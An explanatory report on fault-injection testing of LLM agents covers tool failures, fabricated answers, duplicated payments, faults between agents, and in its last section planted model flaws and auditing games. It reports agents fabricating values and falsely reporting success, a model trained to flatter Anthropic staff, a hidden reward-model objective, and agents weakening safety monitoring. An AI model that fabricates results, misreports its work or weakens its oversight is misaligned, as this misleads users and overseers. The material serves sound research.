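When a tool call fails, an AI agent may retry it, use another tool, tell the user about the problem, or make up an answer. Engineers cannot predict which it will do by reading its code, so researchers make the tools fail on purpose, many times, and record what the agent does.

### Between the agent and the tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool calls and replies. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the agent and the tool and looks to each like the other. For each call, it identifies the requested tool and determines whether to inject a fault. If so, it blocks the call or alters the reply. It records what it did for every call. Engineers do not have to change the agent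 or the tool, whereas Netflix had to build FIT into its services' shared libraries.

Suppose a refund agent asks a tool for the price of an order, and the correct reply is £40. The injector can cause five main types of fault:

| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | A message such as "access denied" |
| Delay | £40, but 30 seconds late |
| Silence | Nothing |
| Malformed reply | The wrong type of data, such as a list instead of a number |
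| Plausible wrong value | £56 |

Faults also differ in *persistence*. A permanent fault affects every call until somebody repairs the tool. A transient fault affects one call and then clears, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

An agent should retry after a transient fault. After a permanent one, it should look for the information it needs with another tool, and if no other tool has it, stop and tell the user. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tests all three responses with seven models on ten sets of tasks. Faults lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

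### Faults taken from bug reports

To decide how often to inject each fault, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools, then sorted them using GPT-4o, a language model. About a quarter described a failure, most often an explicit error. MCP-Injector then injected each combination of fault and persistence with a probability matching its share of the reports.

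In this mix, 91.3% of the faults are permanent, 8% are intermittent and less than 1% are transient. Real tools probably have a larger share of transient faults, because people rarely report an error that goes away when they try again. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail.

The experiment used 25 tasks and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion weights. Each model ran in three frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with faults. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. The idle injector made no clear difference to the scores.

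Another model graded the answers out of 10. Faults cut the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23, counting runs that ended without an answer as zero. Excluding those runs, the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53. With faults, the smaller model produced an answer in 95.6% of its runs and the larger one in 91.1%.

The evidence for the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is thin. The two models completed 215 and 205 of their 225 runs, and if they were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. Half of the gap was present even without faults. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's (3.68 against 3.26). Relative to its own fault-free score, the larger model held up no better than the smaller one, but the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate advantage for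 either. The comparison also covers only two models from one family, which is too few to show how size affects agents in general.

### What the falling score measures

Agents lost much of their score for not providing information that none of them could have obtained. MCP-Injector usually injected a permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every tool for the rest of the run. Of the 1,905 faults it injected, 99.5% were permanent. An agent that received "access denied" gained nothing by retrying or switching tools. The best it could do was report the problem, which earned little credit from the grader. One agent told the user that it could not search a map and offered to try a different approach, but it scored zero on every measure.

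Permanent explicit errors make up 66% of the mix. Suppose an agent honestly reported every one of them, scored zero each time, and averaged its usual 8.08 in its other runs. Its overall average would be roughly 0.34 × 8.08 ≈ 2.7, below the 3.23 that the real agents scored.

The real agents earned some of their points by answering without the tools. Iannillo and colleagues looked for runs that the grader scored as having a reasonable answer but almost no appropriate tool use. They found 27 among the 450 runs with faults, but also 21 among the 450 runs with the idle injector, so faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could reach it. One of these agents converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

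Answering from memory is usually harmless for unit conversions but riskier for facts that change. When an agent could not access a list of upcoming AI conferences, it described them from memory and scored 9.4. A user could not tell that the agent had not looked anything up, or that the dates might be old.

### Tests that leave a way out

Other tests give agents a better chance to recover. An early one was ReliabilityBench, which Gupta used for the experiments with reworded requests described earlier. It included 1,280 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far weaker than current models. Many of the faults were temporary, and agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when timeouts were the only fault.

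ReliabilityBench reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The earlier figure of 59% for five successes in a row was a pass^5. The measure is useful for a company that needs a task to work every time. However, Gupta tested only k = 2, so the results are weak evidence about longer runs of success.

Gupta also compared ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). If the designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so the experiment does not show that reflection makes agents worse at recovering.

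*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test called ToolMaze. Its 400 tasks chain together simulated tools, and the researchers worked out every valid way to finish each task in advance. Three-quarters of the tasks offer another route if a tool breaks. In the rest, an agent passes by stopping when it hits a permanent fault. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the models recovered, on average, when their instructions warned them that tools might fail.

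| | Fault clears after one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong reply in the right format | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference. When there were no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks. Temporary explicit errors reduced that to 49%, and the warning brought it back to 75.5%. With temporary wrong replies, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 7% to 43%, still well short of its 71% without faults. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) similarly reports that a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools turned most of the agents' failures into successes, so most of the failed tasks had been possible and the agents had failed to diagnose the problem.

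ToolMaze also gives better evidence about model size. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate about 18 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only about 5 points higher. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better on both measures.

### Errors that agents do not retry

An agent that doesn't retry failed tool calls has a latent fault. The fault stays hidden in demonstrations where the network is reliable, but when a connection drops, the agent abandons a task that a second attempt would have completed.

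Whether a model retries a failed tool call can depend on where the error message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. An error normally reaches the model as the tool's reply. When a temporary error appeared there, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Those five models almost always retried when the researchers presented the same error as a note in the user's message.

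However, the note made two of the models worse at stopping when a retry could not help, unless it also told them what to do. Even with that advice, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling a tool that could not work. The researchers had deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the note in the user's original request. The model stopped in none of 60 cases when they added "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when they instead put a new message after the failed call.

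Woo and colleagues then built the best arrangement into the software that runs the model. The software keeps the failed call in the conversation and adds a new message with the error and one sentence of advice. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software infers the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of errors. Another program, which received the exact injected fault as input, scored 17 to 19 points higher than this software. Tools could supply this information by stating in each error message whether a retry is likely to help.

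Agents also retry when they should stop. In the longest case that Iannillo and colleagues found, an agent called the same broken tool 12 times in a row. The planning notes that the larger model wrote between calls suggest that it tended to assume it had formatted its request incorrectly, so it changed a detail and tried again. It did not work out whether the fault was temporary or permanent in any of the notes that the researchers examined.

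How an agent responds to a failed call also depends on its framework. In one of the three frameworks, which makes a new plan after every round of calls, agents responded to 68% of failures by calling a different tool. In OpenAI's framework, agents made no further calls after 49% of failures and answered with the information they had. Scores fell least in the third framework, LangChain, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. LangChain's agents also made fewer calls than those in the framework that replans, so they encountered fewer faults.

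### Data that looks right

An explicit error is a clear sign to the agent that something is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much this helps by running six models 1,920 times on 24 multi-step tasks. Most runs included one injected fault, and a language model then judged whether the agent's response treated the tool's reply as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of cases after an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low.

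Even 58.8% is too generous, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault. Some of those reports concerned genuine errors in the simulated services. Suppose a share d of agents notice the wrong value, and the others report some problem at the usual background rate. Then

d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, so d ≈ 0.44.

The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. By this estimate, agents overlook more than half of the wrong values but only about one explicit error in eight.

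Kraishan also added a line to the instructions asking two of the models to check each result, and it made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with the large effect of the warning in ToolMaze. The difference may be because the ToolMaze warning also explained how to recover, or because some wrong replies are easier to spot than others. An agent can notice that a negative stock count is wrong, but it can't tell that a price of £56 should be £40 unless it can look up the price somewhere else.

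Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied the answers that agents go on to give. Their agents worked with real files and databases, and the researchers compared each final answer with the correct one. They classed an answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the share of fabrications ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. The type of fault made a large difference:

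| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing or altered | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Its arithmetic was right, but it hadn't noticed that rows were missing, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for the error. The word fits better when a tool denies access and the agent supplies a number anyway.

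Woo and colleagues saw this in a coding agent that had to fetch data and save a result. When the data service refused access, the agent saved an invented result in 5 of 12 runs. When the refusal came with an added message explaining the error, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. The persistent agents had at least detected the fault. To check that the content of the tool's reply was responsible for the fabrication, the researchers changed only what the faulty tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16% when it replied that the data was unavailable.

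Step-by-step reasoning seems to help. When the researchers made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrications rose from 17% to 26%. But Kraishan found that models designed for longer reasoning detected fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. The two results are compatible, because a model may need some reasoning to detect a fault but not benefit from more.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that combines a second, stronger model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in the tools' replies, and recalculates some totals. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. The monitor cut fabrications from 17% to 11% and raised correct answers from 46% to 56%. It helped much less when data was missing, cutting fabrications only from 38% to 32%. If a tool returns only half the rows, the agent's total still matches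 the data it received. A more direct remedy would be for the tool to include the expected number of rows in its reply, so that ordinary code could detect when some are missing.

### Actions whose confirmation is lost

Retrying is usually safe when an agent is only reading data, but it can do harm when the agent is changing something. Suppose the refund agent tries to send a customer £40 and sees only a timeout. A retry may pay the customer twice if only the reply was lost. But if the request was lost and the agent assumes the payment went through, the customer never gets the refund.

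Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that guards against both mistakes. The software records each action before attempting it and gives it an *idempotency key*, a reference number that lets the receiving service carry out the action only once, even if the request arrives repeatedly. After a crash, the software checks with the receiving service whether the action happened. Xu replayed 96 recorded model replies, so the experiment tests the software around the model, not the model's judgement.

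In 200 trials, the software either crashed just after an action took effect or received the same request twice. The full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117 trials. In another 100 trials, with lost or delayed replies, the full version again never repeated an action, while the simpler versions did so in 66.

The figure of 66 depends on the mix of tasks. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the 34 changes to a case's status, because the receiving service accepted each change only if the case was still in the previous status. Repeating a ticket update also does little damage because it writes the same value again, whereas repeating a payment costs money.

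Software can avoid duplicates and still be unable to tell whether an action took place. When Xu switched off only the step that asks the receiving service about the action, the service still rejected repeats, so there were no duplicates. But in all 100 trials in which the software crashed after the action, it could not tell whether the action had taken place. In the refund example, the customer would get £40 exactly once, but the order might stay unmarked until a member of staff investigated. With the step switched on, the software could tell every time.

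The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one (3.0 versus 20.6 on a Windows computer, and 42 versus 319 on Linux). This would rarely matter for a single agent, because the typical extra delay on the slower Windows computer was about 0.09 seconds and a model usually takes seconds to choose its next step. It would matter more for a service that handles thousands of agents. The safeguards can also fail. When Xu injected faults into the step where the software saves its own records, the software left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

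*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested live agents with nine recent models in 25,930 runs. All had instructions to perform each action exactly once. When a timeout hid a completed action, the strongest models nearly always checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models.

Checking whether a request went through doesn't prevent a duplicate if the request is still on its way. For example, an agent sends a payment, sees a timeout, finds nothing in the list of payments, and sends the payment again. The first payment then arrives 90 seconds after it was sent, so the payment is made twice. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs.

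Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee the customer is paid exactly once unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until a delayed payment request arrives, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it, and if the original was only delayed and arrives later, the customer is paid twice.

Waiting helps only if delays are short. In one set of simulated faults, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 13% of requests would therefore still be on their way after an hour (ln(7200/3600) ÷ ln(7200/40)).

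Idempotency keys work much better. When Li made every service accept them, agents used them in 98% of runs without any other change, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. By contrast, adding software that automatically retried failed calls reduced the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Adding automatic retries to an agent that gives up too easily may therefore create a new latent fault, unless the retries reuse the same key.

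Agents rarely noticed that they had duplicated an action. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a test that relied on the agent's report would have counted those runs as successes. Li found the duplicates by checking the simulated services' own records of every payment, email and other action.

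## How do faults spread between AI agents?

Developers often split a long task among several AI agents, with one planning the work, another carrying it out, and a third checking the result. If the agent doing the work accepts a wrong price from a broken tool, it passes the price on, and the next agent has even less reason to doubt it. Messages between agents can also go wrong in transit, even when every agent and tool is working.

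### Why a damaged message can pass for a good one

Computer networks detect most damaged data with a *checksum*, a number that the sender calculates from the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the data if the results differ. Ordinary programs also exchange messages in a fixed format, so a program that expects an order number and a price can reject a message with no price.

Checks such as checksums are much less useful when agents write to each other in ordinary language. Suppose one agent tells another to refund £40 once the customer has returned a lamp, and a limit on message length cuts this to "Refund £40". The cut happens before the network calculates the checksum, so the checksum matches. The shortened message is also a clear instruction, so the second agent refunds the customer without waiting for the lamp to be returned.

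In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran 3,600 tests with low-level faults such as lost or corrupted packets, the small units into which a network divides data. In 36% of these runs, the faults had no recorded effect on the messages that agents received. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message in any run. Shortened or altered messages therefore seem more likely to come from the software that runs the agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real bug of this kind in PraisonAI, a program for running groups of agents. The program saved the user's message too late, so the agent taking over the task never saw it.

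In one of the runs that Zhou and colleagues traced, a worker agent gathered information from a discussion site and sent its evidence to a verifier, an agent whose job was to check it. The researchers removed three required fields from the message. The rest was still readable, and the verifier accepted the incomplete message when it should have rejected it. The system raised no alarm, and the run counted as a failure.

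The final answer in that run was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the test also required complete evidence. The study's failure rates therefore include some runs in which a user would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Where the message goes missing

The full study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, fixing software bugs and office work. Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts:

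- In the *sequential* layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In the *hierarchical* layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and makes the decision.
- The *flat* layout is the sequential one with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

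The researchers injected faults into the request for work, the result a tool returns, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it. At the handoff, they dropped the message, delayed it past its deadline, replaced it with an old one, changed its meaning, or removed part of it.

In the main experiment, faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Agents would have failed some of these tasks anyway, so a better measure is how often faults caused failures on tasks that the same agents completed without a fault. That rate was 96.5% to 97.2% in the sequential and hierarchical layouts and 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat layout, depending on the model.

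The researchers had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning the agents carried on without an immediate rejection or stop. The silent share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing and 26.3% when its meaning had changed. It was zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, because the next agent had nothing to work with.

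The effect of losing a message depended heavily on which message was lost. The table shows success rates on website administration tasks for DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models, counting only tasks that succeeded when no fault was injected.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for work | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
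| Handoff of evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker uses its tools repeatedly, so it can often get another result after losing one. In 82 of the 110 traced sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a tool result, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. By the handoff, the worker had finished using its tools. No agent went back for the evidence, so every run without the extra link failed.

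In three of the other kinds of task, agents never looked again for lost information. Losing either the request or the tool result made every run of those tasks fail in all three layouts.

### A second route to the evidence

Across all the faults in the main experiment, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The extra link explains nearly all of the difference. When the handoff message was lost, 584 runs that failed in the sequential layout succeeded in the flat one, and none did the reverse. When the fault occurred earlier, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point, because both routes then carried the same fault.

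The choice of faults favoured the flat layout. Five of the six fault conditions affected the handoff, and the flat layout's extra link copied the evidence before the injector could reach it. The flat layout therefore had an advantage of about 60 points for faults at the handoff and almost none for the rest. If only a third of the faults had affected the handoff, the overall advantage would have been about 20 points instead of 50.

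Some invented figures show how much a shared stretch matters. Suppose information passes through five handoffs in a row, and each one damages it 5% of the time. It arrives intact with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. With two completely separate routes, at least one copy arrives intact with probability

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵)² ≈ 95%.

If the routes share the first two handoffs and separate only for the last three, this falls to

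0.95² × [1 − (1 − 0.95³)²] ≈ 88%.

An agent that is sent two copies of a message still has to recognise which one is intact. This is easy if the other copy never arrives, but much harder if it arrives with a paragraph missing. In the bug-fixing tasks, every flat run failed when part of the evidence was removed from one copy, although the deciding agent had received a complete copy through the extra link. Among the runs with complete records that Zhou and colleagues matched across layouts, switching from the sequential to the flat layout cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%. But silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs, so they made up about half of the remaining failures.

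Agents also overlook good evidence when nobody has injected a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds that a mistake typically passed through five recorded steps before it had a visible effect. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents did not use it.

Changing the model helped much less than changing the layout. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 cases that they had run with every combination of model and layout. Switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat layout fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. This is partly unavoidable, since no model can use evidence it never receives. The other two models were Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion weights, so the comparison leaves out the strongest models available in 2026. A stronger model might more often notice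 that something was missing and ask for it again.

### When added protection fails

Zhou and colleagues then added two kinds of protection and tested them in 1,098 runs. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent and, if not, fetches it again from the source. Of 106 runs that had failed without protection, resending rescued 72 and checking rescued the other 34. The two never rescued the same run, so a system that faces both kinds of fault needs both.

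Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. The researchers tested this by corrupting the evidence in more and more places. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, before and after they added both protections.

| What the fault corrupts | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first handoff and every new copy | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
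| Every route to the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The second row may be closer to a real fault, because a bug that shortens one long message will probably shorten the next one too. An engineer who tested only the first row would conclude that the protection always works, so tests of this kind of protection should leave the fault in place during recovery.

The check also needs a list of what the evidence must contain. Developers can write one for a task with fixed fields, such as an order number and a price, but it is much harder to list everything an agent's summary of a long contract should mention.

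### Cutting the model's replies short

AgentChaos, which Gou Tan and colleagues presented in August 2026, instead injects faults into the replies that agents receive from their language model. It intercepts the replies as they arrive over the network, so developers do not have to change the agents' code. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 settings. Of these, 48 combine one of six types of fault with one of two targets (the text of a reply or a tool call in it) and one of four timing patterns. Another eight are compound or special cases, such as replaying an old reply, and the remaining nine inject faults at chosen positions in a run.

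The developers ran five agent systems with four models. The table shows how many percentage points the average fault took off the success rate of four of these systems on a set of programming problems.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
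| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder is a pipeline in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work in turn. In MAD, agents debate an answer, and in AutoGen and EvoMAC they revise their work repeatedly. The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost 0.87 points, but it worked on different problems, so its result can't be compared with the others.

The developers claim that the robustness ranking is the same for all four models. Their figures support this only for MapCoder, which always comes last. With Claude, MAD loses more than AutoGen and EvoMAC, but with GPT-5.2 the order of these three is reversed. The differences between them are also small, so the experiment does not show which is most robust.

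MapCoder's losses are large enough to be convincing, and its layout plausibly explains them. If a fault cuts off the planner's reply, the coder may write a program for only half the plan, and every later step builds on the wrong program. In pipelines, a single early fault lowered success by as much as 84%. But MapCoder is only one pipeline, and its poor results may partly reflect how its developers wrote it.

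Truncation, in which the tool keeps only the first 30% of a reply, did more harm than any other fault. Agents often retry after a server error, but they treat a truncated reply as complete. Garbled characters lowered success by less than 7 points, presumably because agents can easily spot them or understand the text despite them.

Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose. AgentChaos tested several methods for identifying which type of fault had caused a run to fail. They were right less than 53% of the time overall and only 4.3% of the time for truncation. Picking one of the six types at random would be right about 17% of the time, so the methods consistently mistook truncation for something else. According to AgentChaos, developers tend to blame the model's ability, so a company might pay for a better model when it only needed to raise the limit on reply length. Many model suppliers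 include a field stating why a reply ended, and ordinary code could catch some of these cases by checking it.

### Faulty agents and obedient judges

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages. Systems with a linear layout lost 23.7 points on average, flat ones 10.5 and hierarchical ones 5.5.

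This result seems to conflict with the communication-fault study, where the flat layout did best and the hierarchical one did badly, because the two studies use the same labels for different layouts. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, a judge or lead agent saw several agents' answers to the same problem, while the supervisor in the later study had only one worker. In both studies, the layout that did best gave the deciding agent more than one version of the information it needed. The size of the gap between layouts in Huang and colleagues' study is less certain, because one linear system and one flat system did only programming, the task that suffered most from errors.

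Subtle mistakes again did more harm than obvious ones. Code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered scores more than code with invalid syntax. In one example, an agent spotted a bug but accepted the same code once it had a comment marking the bug as fixed. An obvious mistake could even help, because it prompted another agent to ask for corrections, and the first agent then fixed an older bug as well.

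Huang and colleagues also told agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector to correct messages. In one linear system, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%. Another copy of the same model could recognise the inserted mistakes, but it may not recognise mistakes the model makes on its own.

A reviewer also helps only if its instructions let it disagree. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables and uses a judge to check each answer. They told the judge to trust the answers unconditionally, then put mistakes in them. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved before. With GPT-5, a stronger model, it solved only 6.3%, because the judge followed the instruction to trust the answers.

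The researchers conclude that a more capable model can make a system less robust. This was true in their test, but the injected instruction had switched off the safeguard, and developers normally want a model to follow its instructions. The result is a better reason to protect the judge's instructions from unwanted changes than to choose a less obedient judge.

Jia and colleagues also report that agents arranged in a loop of criticism and correction withstand faults better than agents arranged in a pipeline. After they corrupted the agents' plans, Table-Critic still solved more than 89% of the tasks it had solved before, while MetaGPT, a pipeline that writes software, solved as few as 44%. But the two systems did different tasks, so the arrangement of agents may not explain the whole difference. When messages were duplicated or misdirected, MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks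 it had solved before. Ordinary code filtered out the unwanted messages before any agent read them.

### Known faults and known answers

Researchers can measure how a fault spreads because they know where they put it and what the agents should have answered. *Aegis* inserted errors into successful runs to build a collection of 9,533 runs, each with a known faulty agent, for training and testing diagnostic tools. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) ran agents on the same inputs with and without a fault, so that a diagnostic tool could compare the two runs. An engineer investigating a real failure usually has no fault-free run to compare it with and may not know the right answer.

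Even in an experiment, the right answer can be debatable. Jia and colleagues describe a customer who wants a program that takes 10% off orders over $100. They then add a requirement that the discount must not exceed $5, which they call a contradiction that the agents should notice. But a program can satisfy both rules by capping the discount, so every order over $100 gets exactly $5 off. A careful agent might ask about such an odd request, but an agent that writes the capped version has arguably done what the customer asked. In another of their examples, a fault changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". An agent that receives only the vaguer request cannot know what the customer wanted.

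Engineers can test some safeguards without knowing the right answer to the task. They can delete a required field from a message and see whether the verifier rejects the message, then leave the fault in place and see whether the agents stop or carry on. They need only a list of required fields to do this. The test would have exposed the verifier that accepted incomplete evidence from the discussion site, even though the final answer was correct.

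## Can fault injection expose a flaw in the model itself?

The experiments described so far break a tool, a message, a server or a number in memory and observe how the rest of the system responds. A model can also misbehave because of something it learned in training. For one test, researchers trained a model to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Shutting down servers would never expose this flaw, because it has no effect until someone from Anthropic asks for an opinion. To find a latent fault like this, a tester has to vary who is asking, what they want and what happened earlier in the conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a real failure with no broken component, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

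### Is this still fault injection?

*Red-teaming*, in which people look for requests that make a model misbehave, is not fault injection by the usual definition, because the testers leave the system intact. This makes the results harder to interpret. An engineer with 100 services can break each one in turn, and she knows which one she broke. A red-teamer cannot list every situation a model may meet, and after a bad answer has to work out which detail of the conversation caused it. If all the answers are good, the model may have no flaw, or the red-teamer may have missed the trigger.

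Fault injection and red-teaming can be treated as one method because both assume that a working system has hidden faults, and both create the conditions that trigger those faults instead of waiting for them to appear. Niño's test of a banking agent, in which a customer only mentions a laptop she might buy, came from a method for designing chaos experiments. A red-teamer can also use a control group by asking the same question twice and changing one detail, such as the user's employer.

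Red-teaming and fault injection share this logic, but a red-teamer does not start with a known fault. Researchers can provide one by planting a flaw in a model. This is fault injection in the strict sense, but it tests the people and tools that search for flaws rather than the model.

### Asking again, and asking differently

The easiest way to vary the situation is to repeat a question and reword it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

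The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved at least one question in every family of variants. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Another model solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

Random errors alone would explain some of the drop, since 0.97⁴ is about 89%. But even at 97% accuracy, a model given 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 30 wrong, and a demonstration with a handful of tasks would probably not reveal these errors.

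The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Repeating and rewording questions works well when anyone can check the answer and the flaw appears fairly often. It would not expose a model that flatters Anthropic's researchers unless one of the reworded questions happened to mention Anthropic.

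### Estimating what the search missed

Testers who find few flaws in a model need to know whether it has few or they searched badly. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in programs to answer the same question. The same calculation was used earlier in this report for staff who review an agent's replies.

Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, or 75%, along with 30 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, then

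natural flaws in total ≈ 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40,

so 10 remain. If natural flaws are only half as easy to find, the total is 30 ÷ 0.375 = 80, and 50 remain.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same correction to audits of AI systems, dividing the number of failures found by the detection rate. If nobody knows the detection rate, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well the system behaves. The system's behaviour can appear steady in audits while actually getting worse, if the newer failures are harder to detect.

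A programmer can plant 20 bugs in one program, but researchers who test language models more often train one flaw into each of several models. They call these models *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues proposed such games in 2025 to check whether an audit would catch a real problem. They trained a model with a hidden objective of earning high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

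People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that searched the same model. An agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

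Pooling helped less than it might have. If attempts were independent, four would be enough for about a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) that at least one succeeded. The agents may have overlooked the same clues, or the pooling step may have discarded some correct answers. Anthropic also developed its agents on this model, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

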